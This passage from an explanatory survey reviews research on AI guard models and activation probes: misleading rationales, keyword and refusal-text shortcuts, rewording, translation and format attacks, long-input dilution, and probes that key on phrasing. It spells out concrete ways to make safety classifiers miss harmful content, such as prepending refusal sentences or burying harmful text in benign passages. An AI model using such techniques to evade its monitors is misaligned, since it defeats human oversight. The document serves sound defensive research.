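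Wang, Zhao and colleagues looked for two kinds of error in the rationales. In visual hallucination, the rationale describes something that isn't in the image. To detect this, one language model split each rationale into small factual claims, and a second model checked each claim against the image. In safety attribution hallucination, the rationale describes the image correctly but misinterprets it. The guard model may find harm in a harmless meme, interpret a harmful meme as harmless, or flag a harmful meme for the wrong reason, such as by naming the wrong target. The researchers measured this second kind of error only in rationales without visual errors.

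Both kinds were common. Between about 13% and 49% of the visual claims had no support in the image, depending on the model, method and collection. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, asked to reason and then decide, gave the wrong reason for 8.5% of the misogynous memes it correctly flagged and for 33% of the Pride memes, where the "reason" was the stance the meme took. A benchmark that scores only verdicts would count all of these answers as correct.

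Methods that improved the verdicts often made the descriptions worse. On the COVID-19 memes, U-CoT+ raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 60.5% to 72.6%, while the share of unsupported claims rose from 31% to 41%. DeepEyes, which trains the model to zoom in, raised accuracy to 75.4% and the share of unsupported claims to 34%.

The effect of model size is more mixed than Wang, Zhao and colleagues suggest. With simple reasoning, the larger Qwen2.5 model made more unsupported visual claims than the smaller one on all four collections, but the larger Qwen3 model made fewer on all four. The larger model was better at safety attribution, or judging what the image meant, in all eight of these comparisons.

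Wang, Zhao and colleagues also trained a guard model with a reward for accurate descriptions. The model earned an extra reward when using the image tools made a description more accurate than one written without them. On the COVID-19 memes, only 5.5% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 28.6% for Thyme, a similar guard model without this reward. Accuracy was almost the same, at 78.0% and 78.9%. But the same fact-checking procedure produced both the reward and the test scores, and a model can raise its score by making fewer specific claims.

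In one of the paper's examples, a meme shows a man holding a bottle of bleach, with captions that call it medicine and suggest it kills the virus. Thyme described the bottle as cough drops and classified the meme as harmless. The newly trained model correctly classified it as harmful, but its rationale mentions only "a product". The rationale has no visual errors, but it leaves out the fact that makes the meme dangerous, which is that the product is bleach.

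Thyme's rationale is false, but it may be the more faithful of the two. If Thyme misidentified the bleach as cough drops, that would explain why it detected no harm. An engineer could use this to fix the model, but would get little help from the vaguer rationale.

### Replacing the explanation with unrelated text

Some guardrails give their reasons to an AI agent instead of a person. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as sending messages or editing files. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a guardrail that predicts the consequences of each action an agent proposes. If the predicted risk is too high, the guardrail blocks the action and returns an explanation, and the agent tries again. For example, if the agent proposes publishing a report that contains personal details, the guardrail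 could block this and advise the agent to remove them first.

To test whether the content of this feedback matters, Zhao and colleagues replaced the explanation with unrelated text, for instance a remark that the workspace contains several folders. The table gives results for Qwen3.5-27B on simulated digital work, where both scores run from 0 to 100:

| Feedback to the agent | Safety adherence | Task completion |
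|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal guardrail | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgement and advice reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |

With an irrelevant explanation, measured safety rose by 3.5 points and task completion fell by 10.5. The guardrail kept its original judgement of whether each action was risky and could still block on that basis, so the safety result doesn't show that the explanations were useless for safety. The agent lost information about how to fix a blocked action. It also lost the guardrail's policy information, suggested actions and numerical risk score, so the drop in task completion can't be attributed to the explanation alone.

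The last row helps explain the rise in safety. When the guardrail's judgements were reversed, the agent finished very little, so it had fewer chances to break rules. A high safety score therefore doesn't show that an agent understood or followed the reasons it received.

The pattern also depends on the agent. GLM-5.3-Flash behaved like Qwen, but for Gemini-3.7-Flash, unrelated explanations lowered both safety and task completion. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues made the predictions optional advice that could not block anything. On the same digital tasks, the four agents changed their next action after 88% to 95% of consultations, but the recorded rate of corrections from unsafe to safe never exceeded 20%, so a changed action does not by itself show that an agent used the content of the advice.

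### LR-GUARD and traces on demand

Writing out reasons for every request takes time, and most of those reasons will never be read. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) introduces LR-GUARD, a guard model that keeps its reasoning internal and produces a written version only when someone asks for it.

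LR-GUARD learns from a teacher model, ARBITER, which writes two opposing arguments and then compares them. LR-GUARD replaces this text with 32 special tokens, eight for each argument and sixteen for the comparison. Training makes the tokens' activations resemble ARBITER's at the corresponding stage. LR-GUARD processes all the tokens in a single pass, then writes its verdict and the phrases it flags as unsafe.

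If someone wants the reasons, a second set of trained weights uses the stored internal states from the first pass to write out the two arguments and the comparison, which Islam and colleagues call a reasoning trace. LR-GUARD detects unsafe prompts about as well as ARBITER and is much faster. With prompts in batches of 50, LR-GUARD took 0.06 seconds per prompt, or 0.15 seconds with the trace, compared with 0.66 seconds for ARBITER.

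The model writes the trace after the verdict and never feeds it back, so the text itself has no effect on the decision. The model learned to reproduce what ARBITER wrote about the same prompt, so a good trace is mainly evidence of what ARBITER would have said, rather than of the model's hidden reasoning.

It could still be evidence about LR-GUARD if the internal states carried those arguments. Islam and colleagues tested the states by replacing them with states from a different prompt. The model's confidence in the correct label rose on average when the other prompt had the same label, and generally fell when it had the opposite label. This is causal evidence that the states affect the verdict.

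This result doesn't show that the states contain the arguments in the trace. A state that carried only "this looks unsafe" would produce the same result. If the verdict relied on an argument specific to the prompt, replacing it with an argument about another prompt would probably have reduced confidence, even if both prompts had the same label. But confidence rose, perhaps because the replacement states all came from prompts that the model had classified correctly.

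The second set of weights also has access to the original prompt, which is part of the stored states, so it might be able to imitate ARBITER from the prompt alone. One way to test this is to swap the 32 internal states, keep the prompt and see whether the trace changes. Islam and colleagues swapped the states to study the verdict but report no such test for the trace.

One annotator compared 100 traces with ARBITER's originals and found that 72% preserved the meaning of all three parts. In 85%, the trace's conclusion agreed with LR-GUARD's own verdict. In the other 15%, the trace didn't support the decision.

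### The case for rationales

An engineer trying to fix a false positive needs to know what caused it, and a rationale is an unreliable guide to that. But a rationale can still help someone appeal a block, even if the guard model wrote it after deciding, because it can show which rule the request allegedly broke and on what facts.

Lin and colleagues give the example of an imaginary online shop whose policy bans a long list of goods, including wildlife and hunting tools. A user asks for selling points for a mousetrap that can also catch weasels, and YuFeng-XGuard puts the request in the banned category with a confidence of 0.67. The model's explanation is that the trap captures wild animals, selling it could break wildlife protection laws, and advertising it online might bypass licensing rules.

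A reviewer can check each of these claims. The request does mention weasels, and the ban on hunting tools may well cover the trap. The policy contains nothing about licences, so the reviewer can ignore that part. The seller can reply that a mousetrap is for pest control, not hunting. If the guard model had returned only a category and a number, neither the reviewer nor the seller would have had anything specific to dispute.

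Rationales can also help a company find mistakes. Wang, Chu and colleagues found that detection was worse where rationales and verdicts were less consistent, so a company could send those cases to a human reviewer. This would work even if the rationales had no influence on the verdicts, but the company would have to run a judge model on every case.

All of this depends on someone checking the rationale against the request and the policy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues warn that a hallucinated rationale can make a wrong decision look well justified. A reviewer who read the rationale about cough drops but didn't open the image would have had no reason to overturn the verdict.

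## What shortcuts do guard models learn, and which internal parts carry them?

A guard model has learned a shortcut when it relies on a cue that is correlated with a label in its training data but doesn't itself make text harmful or safe. The model may do well on a benchmark that resembles its training data and badly on text where the cue no longer predicts harm. Researchers look for shortcuts by comparing the wording of safe and harmful training examples, and they test for them by changing the cue while leaving the rest of the text alone. They can then use ablation to find which parts of the network carry a shortcut.

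### Keyword bias

WildGuard is an open guard model that learned from WildGuardMix, a dataset with many machine-written prompts. The safe prompts in it tend to be questions and the harmful ones tend to be commands. Tasawong, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Safety*, measured how closely each word goes with each label, using local mutual information:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · log( p(y | w) / p(y) )

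Here p(w, y) is how often word w occurs with label y, p(y | w) is how often the label is y when the word is present, and p(y) is how often the label is y overall. A word that is equally common under both labels scores zero. Frequent words score higher because of the first factor. If half of all examples are safe, a word with a frequency of 2% that appears with the label "safe" 80% of the time scores about 0.0075, over a hundred times more than a word with a frequency of 0.01% that always appears with "safe". The measure therefore finds common words that a model could use in many verdicts. In WildGuard's training data, the five most strongly associated with "safe" were the question mark, "I" and three words that often begin questions.

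Tasawong and colleagues then tested whether guard models use these words. They gave WildGuard and NemoGuard, a guard model from NVIDIA, meaningless jumbles of words associated with the harmful label. Both models generally flagged more of these jumbles as the number of words grew, and flagged them more often than jumbles of random vocabulary words. The researchers also added words associated with the safe label to 683 harmful prompts. WildGuard then missed 20 of the prompts and NemoGuard missed 135. The models' recall on the same benchmark implies about 5 and 40 misses beforehand, so the effect was small for WildGuard and substantial for NemoGuard.

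The table shows WildGuard's precision on six benchmarks, with the average share of words in each benchmark's safe prompts that come from the two keyword lists:

| Dataset | Safe-associated words | Harmful-associated words | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard's training data | 33.0% | 16.5% | |
| XSTest | 29.4% | 13.2% | 98.4% |
| WildGuardTest | 17.5% | 27.6% | 92.6% |
| JailbreakBench | 3.7% | 31.2% | 68.8% |
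| OpenAI Moderation | 7.3% | 26.3% | 58.2% |
| ToxicChat | 10.7% | 23.8% | 57.4% |
| OR-Bench | 14.6% | 29.8% | 39.9% |

Precision is highest on XSTest, whose safe prompts have nearly the same vocabulary as the safe training prompts, and is up to 58 points lower elsewhere. Keywords can't explain all of this difference, because precision also falls when harmful prompts are rare, and *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) lists ToxicChat as only 7% harmful and XSTest as 44%. WildGuardTest doesn't fit the keyword explanation either, since its safe prompts contain more harmful-associated than safe-associated words and precision is still 92.6%. The best evidence that WildGuard does more than detect keywords is that it caught 91.5% of the harmful prompts in XSTest, even though they contain far more safe-associated words (36%) than harmful-associated ones (14%).

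To reduce the bias without retraining, Tasawong and colleagues scored each prompt twice, once as written and once with its words in random order. Shuffling removes most of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, so the second score estimates what the words contribute by themselves. They subtracted part of it from the first:

adjusted score = f(x) − α · λ · f(shuffled x)

The constant α sets the strength of the correction, and the weight λ depends on how many words in the prompt are on the keyword list. At full strength, correcting for harmful-associated words raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Correcting for safe-associated words raised recall to 95.0% but lowered precision to 65.1%. The best F1 at any strength was 80.8, up from 79.6 without correction. The gain is small because the keywords had also been producing correct verdicts, and subtracting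 their influence doesn't make the model better at identifying what a prompt asks for.

### Rewording, translation and format

If a guard model classifies text by its meaning, its verdict shouldn't change when only the wording does. Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tested this in *Guarding the Meaning* by giving six guard models reworded versions of a chat model's answers. Of the answers that Llama Guard 3 8B had confidently classified as unsafe, half had at least one rewording that it classified as safe. The reverse happened for only 0.25% of the answers it had confidently classified as safe. The same small language model wrote and checked the rewordings, so some may have changed the meaning. But the guard models' scores also varied within a set of refusals that people wrote and checked by hand, where that doubt doesn't apply. In one example, a guard model gave safety scores of 0.98 and 0.41 to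 two ways of declining a request, which put them on opposite sides of its threshold.

Pinneri and Louizos retrained the guard models to give every version of an answer the same score. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy on a separate benchmark rose by two points. The results depended heavily on the target score. Training towards the average score of each set of versions often produced even fewer flips, but it pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell. The improvement was also less general than they suggest. In styles absent from training, such as legal jargon, flips became rarer among answers that Llama Guard confidently classified as unsafe (from 58% to 37%) but more common among those it confidently classified as safe (from 6.5% to 10.0%).

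Some newer guard models, which check the actions of AI agents, are much less sensitive to rewording. In *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026), rewording instructions in English changed the verdicts of general-purpose guard models at most 1.4 percentage points more often than a placebo edit. Every guard model that reacted to rewording reacted more to translation, which suggests that these models have learned to use the language of a request as a feature.

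*ToolRosetta* (2026) found a similar weakness involving the format of an action. An agent can express the same step as structured data or as a shell command. On one benchmark, switching to the shell form raised the false-positive rates of three specialised guard models by 27 to 47 points, while leading general-purpose models acting as guards stayed stable. The specialised guard model TS-Guard, which learned from actions written as structured data, flipped 15.6 points more verdicts under the shell form than under a placebo. Its recall rose, but its false positives rose more, so it became both more cautious and worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones.

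### Refusals that make harmful text look safe

The most complete account of a shortcut so far comes from Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, who followed one from the training data to the guard models' behaviour and then to their internal parts. They started with the responses to harmful prompts in WildGuardMix and in GR-Train, the dataset behind the guard model GuardReasoner:

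| Response to a harmful prompt | WildGuardMix | GR-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, labelled unharmful | 10,651 | 19,636 |
| Refusal, labelled harmful | 0 | 114 |
| Compliance, labelled unharmful | 2,294 | 2,833 |
| Compliance, labelled harmful | 8,341 | 20,491 |

This pattern arises because developers often collect unharmful responses from chat models with safety training, which tend to refuse, and harmful ones from models without it. A guard model that labeled every refusal unharmful and every other response harmful would be correct on 89% of these WildGuardMix responses and 93% of those in GR-Train. Training on such data would therefore do little to teach a guard model that a response can contain both refusal language and harmful content.

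To test whether guard models had learned this rule, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal sentence to harmful responses and left everything else unchanged. They used three such sentences and counted a failure if any of them worked:

detection failure rate = harmful responses that switch from "harmful" to "unharmful" ÷ all harmful responses

As a control, they repeated the test with three sentences that don't refuse anything. The table shows the results on WildGuardTest, with the added sentence at the start of the response:

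| Guard model | Failures with refusal text | Failures with control text |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 37.72% | 0.71% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 21.71% | 4.98% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 15.96% | 5.67% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 18.09% | 4.61% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 6.38% | 4.26% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 8.87% | 4.96% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 6.03% | 3.90% |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 5.57% | 5.28% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 4.93% | 3.55% |

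WildGuard's result is worse than it looks because it recognised only 67% of the harmful responses before they were altered. Adding the refusal text made it miss more than half of those. For the larger Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard models, the results with the refusal text and the control text differ by only about two points here. The shortcut also appeared when the refusal text was placed elsewhere in the response, and on a second benchmark, Aegis2 Test, where the highest failure rates were 59% for WildGuard and 39% for the smaller Llama Guard. Smaller models were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

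The effect depends on how fully the added text expresses a refusal. When Feng and colleagues built up one refusal sentence piece by piece, WildGuard's failure rate rose from 4.6% for the shortest fragment that expressed a refusal to 21.4% for the whole sentence. A fragment that expressed no refusal caused no failures. So WildGuard seems to detect something close to the meaning of a refusal, but it wrongly treats this as evidence that the rest of the response is harmless.

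In many cases where refusal text flips a guard model's verdict to "unharmful", the model still labels the response as compliance, so it has not mistaken the whole response for a refusal. Feng and colleagues could check this because five of the guard models also label whether a response is a refusal. When the verdict flipped, the refusal label flipped too in 62% of cases for WildGuard, but in only 19% for Qwen3Guard 8B.

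### How far the training data explains it

The two Nemotron guard models were barely more sensitive to refusal text than to control text. They were trained on Aegis2 data, to which its developers had added 5,200 synthetic safe responses that refuse directly, offer alternatives, explain the harm or steer the conversation elsewhere. Feng and colleagues note that this difference is consistent with their account of the training data.

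But the added responses don't break the association that supposedly causes the problem. They are all safe, so they add no harmful responses that contain a refusal, and refusal language could still go with "unharmful" nearly every time in Aegis2. The variety may help because a guard model that relied on refusal language would fail to recognise many of the safe responses, so it has to learn something else. The Nemotron models also differ from WildGuard and GuardReasoner in their underlying language models and training methods, and either difference could matter.

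The case is weaker still for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, because their developers haven't disclosed the mix of refusals and labels in the training data, so outsiders can't check whether it has the same imbalance. Such an imbalance would be expected to produce the shortcut seen in their behaviour, but so could other causes, for example if a guard model inherited the association from the chat model it started as. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model on data that differ only in how often refusals come with harmful content, and then compare their failure rates.

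### Switching off the shortcut

Feng and colleagues next looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons that carry the shortcut. They froze the guard model's weights and gave each head and neuron a gate that is either on (1) or off (0). Such a gate has no useful gradient for training, so each one is controlled by a trainable number t. The gate is on when σ(t) is above 0.5, and training uses the gradient of the smooth function σ(t) instead.

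The gates divide the heads and neurons into two groups, and training runs the model once with each group. The first version, with gates M, should reproduce the original guard model's normal outputs. The second has every gate reversed (1 − M) and should reproduce its mistakes on responses with refusal text. Training minimises

L = 10 · L_normal(M) + 1 · L_shortcut(1 − M) + 10 · L_size

L_normal and L_shortcut measure how badly each version reproduces its target outputs. L_size penalises the share of parts in the second group, because training could otherwise assign far more parts to the shortcut than the shortcut needs. After training, the researchers permanently set the second group's contributions to zero. For most guard models, they used 300 examples of the shortcut and 150 ordinary responses, half of them real refusals.

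Removing some heads and neurons cut the average failure rate of seven guard models on WildGuardTest from 16.39% to 3.44%. Removing 8.6% of them from WildGuard cut its rate from 37.72% to 2.85%, and removing 0.7% from Qwen3Guard 8B cut its rate to zero. The gates were trained only on refusal text at the start of a response, but failures from text in the middle also fell, from 7.66% to 2.28%, as did failures from text at the end, from 12.17% to 2.82%. On BeaverTails, which was not used in training, the rate fell from 17% to 4%. The same parts must therefore cause much of the effect in all these settings.

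In the guard models that answer directly, the first group of parts was trained only to reproduce normal behaviour on ordinary responses, not to give the right verdict on responses with refusal text. The improvement came from removing the second group, which is better evidence about where the shortcut is than if training had taught the remaining parts to resist it. In the two GuardReasoner models, which write reasons first, the first group was trained on altered responses. These models improved least, with failure rates of 11.70% and 8.51% after the repair.

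Some of the improvement probably comes from a general shift towards labelling responses "harmful". After the repair, Llama Guard 3 8B failed on 0.35% of responses with refusal text, far below its 4.26% with control text before the repair. Its recall on unaltered responses rose from 62% to 77%, but the paper's F1 scores imply that its precision fell from about 83% to 71%, which means it flagged about 6.4% of unharmful responses, up from 2.6%. Lowering the threshold for "harmful" could have had a similar effect without removing any shortcut. Qwen3Guard 8B's recall and precision hardly changed, so a general shift is less likely to explain its improvement.

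Fixing WildGuard required switching off both heads and neurons. Switching off heads alone left a failure rate of 16%. Switching off neurons alone brought it to zero, but the model then caught only 30% of unaltered harmful responses, so there were fewer detections for alterations to reverse. The successful combination switched off 0.5% of the heads as well as the neurons.

### Recognising real refusals after the repair

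A guard model needs to recognise refusals, since a plain refusal is harmless. If the parts that carry the shortcut also did this, removing them would make the model worse at it. In the five guard models that label refusals, removing these parts lowered the average F1 for recognising refusals only from 87.06 to 86.58, while the share of harmful responses that refusal text could disguise as refusals fell from 25.27% to 7.66%. So the guard models can lose most of the shortcut and still recognise real refusals.

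Feng and colleagues call the two abilities "partially" separable, which seems right. WildGuard recognised 98.0% of real refusals before the repair and 93.1% after it, so some of the removed parts contributed to recognising refusals. Training also rewarded the gates for preserving this ability. The result shows that the network can be divided in a suitable way, but not that the guard model has a distinct mechanism for the shortcut, since training could have found one of many workable divisions. The paper doesn't report the effect of removing an equal number of random heads and neurons, which would have been a useful control.

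### Harmful passages in long inputs

A guard model can also miss a harmful passage because a lot of harmless text surrounds it. This failure needs no misleading cue, so it isn't strictly a shortcut. It looks the same as a shortcut to an operator, but similar experiments can tell the two apart.

Chen, Wu and Hu placed short labelled texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. Across 15 guard models and settings, average recall fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest, while verdicts on safe texts changed little on average. Chen and colleagues describe the decline as steady, but Nemotron Safety Guard V2 had its lowest recall among the reported lengths at about 4,000 words and then partly recovered. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B dropped only from 84% to 69%.

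To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, Chen and colleagues repeated the harmful text until it filled the input. Recall then fell by 18 points instead of 51, so most of the loss occurs because harmful text makes up only a small share of the input.

Attention gives a plausible reason. A head divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens, so harmful text competes with everything around it. In an invented example, a head gives each of 50 harmful tokens 20 times as much weight as a harmless token:

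| Harmless tokens | Share of attention on harmful tokens |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 ÷ 1,200 = 83% |
| 32,000 | 1,000 ÷ 33,000 = 3% |

The head still favors the harmful tokens just as strongly, but they have almost no effect on its output. In six real guard models, the average share of attention from the final token to the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level, and the gap between the scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank with it. The two remained correlated after Chen and colleagues controlled for length, but that alone doesn't show that one causes the other.

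A few heads do much of this work. Chen and colleagues ranked heads by how much more attention they gave to each harmful token than to each harmless one:

selectivity = (attention to harmful text ÷ its length) ÷ (attention to harmless text ÷ its length)

The most consistently selective heads were mostly 40% to 70% of the way through the network. Most of them already attended to the harmful text in the general language models from which the guard models were built, and guard training strengthened them.

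Chen and colleagues tested whether these heads affect the verdict by multiplying the attention that the top 5% of them gave to the harmful text. Multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points, while doing the same with random heads slightly lowered it, so the heads do have an effect. They account for only part of the problem, though, because hiding all the harmless text raised recall by 22 points.

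Chen and colleagues tried two fixes that need no retraining. The first splits a long text into chunks, checks each one and flags the whole text if any chunk is unsafe. The second sharpens attention in the selective heads by dividing their attention scores by a number below one, which exaggerates existing preferences. In the invented example, dividing by 0.5 turns a 20-fold preference into a 400-fold one, and the harmful tokens' share of attention rises from 3% to 38%. Both fixes choose their settings according to the length of the text and whether it is a prompt or a response. The table gives averages for six guard models on the main benchmark:

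| | Original | Chunks | Sharper attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 |
| False-positive rate | 16.9% | 29.4% | 21.9% |
| Processing for the longest texts | 1× | 2.9× | 1.8× |

Averaged over five benchmarks, the gains were 22 and 13 points. False positives are a serious problem for chunking, because every chunk is another chance for a mistake. With 64-word chunks, the guard models flagged 75% of harmless texts at the longest length. If mistakes on different chunks were independent, a false-positive rate of under 0.3% per chunk would be enough to cause this. Choosing the chunk size by text length avoids the worst cases, but a false-positive rate of 29% would still be far too high for most products.

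Dilution also can't explain every error that extra text causes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) studied systems that retrieve documents to help a chat model answer. Adding five harmless Wikipedia documents to harmful requests changed 11% of verdicts on average across five guard models, and 72% of those changes were from right to wrong. A single document was enough to cause most of the changes, but more documents made the changes worse for some guard models. For Llama Guard 4, the share of changes that were from right to wrong rose from 55% with one document to 95% with ten. Dilution may therefore add to an effect that starts as soon as the input no longer looks like a plain request.

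### Vulnerable heads in toxicity classifiers

Shortcuts in a smaller network may depend on a single attention head. In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) studied toxicity classifiers, which judge whether text is abusive or hateful. They trained BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on human-written comments from Jigsaw and machine-written statements about minority groups from ToxiGen. They then made small word changes that caused the classifiers to misjudge the texts. To test each of the 144 heads, they set its output to zero, one head at a time. They called a head vulnerable if the classifier did better on the altered texts without it.

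For RoBERTa on Jigsaw, removing one head raised accuracy on these texts from almost zero to about 70%. The gain was about 50 points for BERT on Jigsaw and 24 for both models on ToxiGen. Removing heads identified on half of the texts worked equally well on the other half. Removing the top two heads lowered accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments by at most 0.6 points.

Only 8% of those ordinary comments were toxic, so accuracy on them mostly reflects how the classifier handles harmless text. Furniturewala and Zubiaga also varied the proportion of toxic texts. Removing the two heads from RoBERTa on Jigsaw raised accuracy on altered texts by 87 points when 10% of them were toxic, but by only 10 points when 90% were. These results imply a gain of about 97 points on harmless altered texts and almost none on toxic ones. For unaltered comments, the same calculation implies that recall fell by about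 41 points. Removing the heads made the classifier much less likely to label anything toxic, which corrected false positives but didn't help it catch disguised abuse. On ToxiGen, removing heads also improved accuracy on toxic texts, by roughly 13 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa. But retraining with altered examples worked better there, giving RoBERTa 59% accuracy on altered texts, compared with 30% from removing heads.

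Llama Guard 2, a much larger guard model, had a different structure. Removing one head in its second layer raised accuracy on altered ToxiGen texts from 3% to 41%. None of its ten most vulnerable heads were among the ten that mattered most for ordinary verdicts, so removing the vulnerable ones might have little effect on those verdicts, although Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure this. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Adversarial Suffixes Reveals Non-Robust Shortcuts of Safety Monitors*, a 2026 workshop paper on four BERT-family classifiers, used interventions to trace certain failures to a small set of neurons in early layers.

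Removing heads also improved accuracy much more for texts about some groups than for others. On ToxiGen, accuracy rose by over 40 points for statements about Native Americans but by as little as 10 for statements about Chinese people. For BERT on Jigsaw, the gain was 50 points for comments about Black people, 58 for comments about White people and 90 for comments about Hindus, though the last figure is based on fewer than 30 comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga take such differences as evidence that individual heads encode biases about particular groups. The differences on Jigsaw could have a simpler explanation. Nearly all of the improvement came from harmless comments, so a group would show a smaller gain if a larger share of the altered comments about it were toxic. Separate results for toxic and harmless comments about each group would show which explanation is right.

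## Do detectors built on a model's internal activity read intent or vocabulary?

Guard models read text, so some understandably come to rely on particular words. A probe works on the activations of a chat model that has already processed the request, so it could respond to the user's intent. Researchers disagree about whether probes do this in practice.

A linear probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

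Here h is an activation, w is the list of learned weights, b is a constant and σ is the squashing function introduced earlier. For example, an activation of only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), with weights (1, 0.5, −2) and b = 0.3, gives a raw score of 2 − 0.5 − 1 + 0.3 = 0.8, so p is 0.69. Training adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for prompts labelled harmful and close to 0 for the rest, and does not change the chat model. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) reports training a probe with about 262,000 parameters, while fine-tuning the same chat model into a classifier added about 90 million.

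An accurate probe may be detecting something other than harm. If the harmful prompts in its training data came from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, the probe can separate them by length, phrasing or vocabulary. The test prompts usually come from the same two datasets and differ in the same ways, so the probe can score well on them whether or not it has learned to detect harm.

### Probes on unfamiliar prompts

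Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes in this way, each on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the last token's activation in the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% on test prompts from the same datasets. They then took probes trained on Alpaca (a set of harmless instructions) and one of two sets of harmful prompts, and tested them on new datasets. Across seven chat models, the probes caught 0% to 31% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench, but correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, a harmless dataset.

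Recall near zero is worse than guessing, so these probes must have classified harmful prompts as harmless fairly systematically. The form of the prompts may explain this. One of the harmful training sets, ForbiddenQuestions, consists of questions, while AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists of instructions. A probe that had learned to treat instructions as harmless would miss nearly all of AdvBench. In WildGuard's training data the pattern is reversed, with safe questions and harmful commands, so a probe trained on it might learn the opposite rule.

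Wang, Wei and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. Most were over 95% accurate on test prompts from the same datasets. This shows that the datasets are easy to tell apart by wording, but not that the probes relied on wording.

The next experiment is better evidence. GPT-4o rewrote harmful prompts so that they became harmless but kept their grammar, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. It then rephrased the harmless versions. The table shows how many of them the probes wrongly flagged, for probes trained with Alpaca as the harmless set:

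| Chat model | AdvBench, same form | AdvBench, rephrased | HarmBench, same form | HarmBench, rephrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6% | 17.3% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 4.0% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.6% | 0.2% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

The probes flagged most of the harmless prompts when they had the form of harmful ones, but far fewer after the prompts were rephrased. So the probes depended on form. The study did not test rephrased harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how much the probes depended on anything else.

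Individual words also affected the results. The probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which include the question about killing a Python process.

Wang, Wei and colleagues conclude that pattern-matching is inherent to probing, but their own results give a reason to doubt this. When they asked three of the chat models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on the same kinds of data. The models can evidently tell which requests are harmful, but a probe trained on two datasets didn't need that information because phrasing was enough to tell the datasets apart.

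### What an AUROC below 0.10 means

*The Illusion of Intent*, a 2026 workshop paper, makes a similar case by removing words. It measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.0, and guessing gives 0.5. Removing the most predictive words lowered the probes' AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10.

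An AUROC of 0.10 means that when a harmful prompt is paired with a harmless one, the harmless one scores higher nine times out of ten. A probe that had only lost its information would have an AUROC of about 0.5, so something in the remaining text must have made harmless prompts score higher than harmful ones. Suppose a probe adds 4 points for an alarming word, which only the harmful prompts contain, and 1 point for a formal tone, which only the harmless prompts have. Harmful prompts score 4 and harmless ones score 1, so the AUROC is 1.0. Without the alarming words, harmful prompts score 0 and harmless ones still score 1, so the AUROC drops to 0.

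Reversing such a probe's outputs would give an AUROC above 0.90. The result therefore shows that the probes relied on the removed words, but it doesn't show that the activations contained no other useful information. Removing words can also make a request harmless. For example, a request for bomb-making instructions may no longer be harmful without the word "bomb", in which case a lower score is correct.

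Pairs of prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent avoid this problem. "How do I stop my ex tracking my phone?" and "How do I track my ex's phone?" use nearly the same words, but only the second suggests harmful intent. *The Illusion of Intent* found that standard probes had weaknesses on such pairs, and proposes training probes on the pairs themselves, which it calls Contrastive Intent Probing. Probes trained this way did substantially better on same-vocabulary pairs, though only in a preliminary pilot.

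### Probes on live traffic

The probe that Cunningham and colleagues built for Claude had much richer training data. It scores every token as Claude writes, not just the last one, using activations from all layers. During training, scores are averaged over 16 consecutive tokens, so that one odd token matters less. Training also gives the most weight to the passages that score highest for harm. Otherwise the probe might learn to flag a harmless opening because harmful text followed it in some examples.

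Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the full system, in which the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a guard model, and found only one serious weakness. The system needed about an eighth of the computation of an earlier one that used two guard models and no probe. It flagged slightly more live traffic, 0.050% against 0.036%, so the probe mainly reduced computation and improved resistance to attack rather than reducing false positives.

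These results show that a probe can be very useful, but not whether it detects intent or vocabulary. By itself, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the guard models did, which we'd expect if it reacts partly to technical vocabulary. Cunningham and colleagues had set its threshold using ordinary conversations, where such vocabulary is presumably much rarer.

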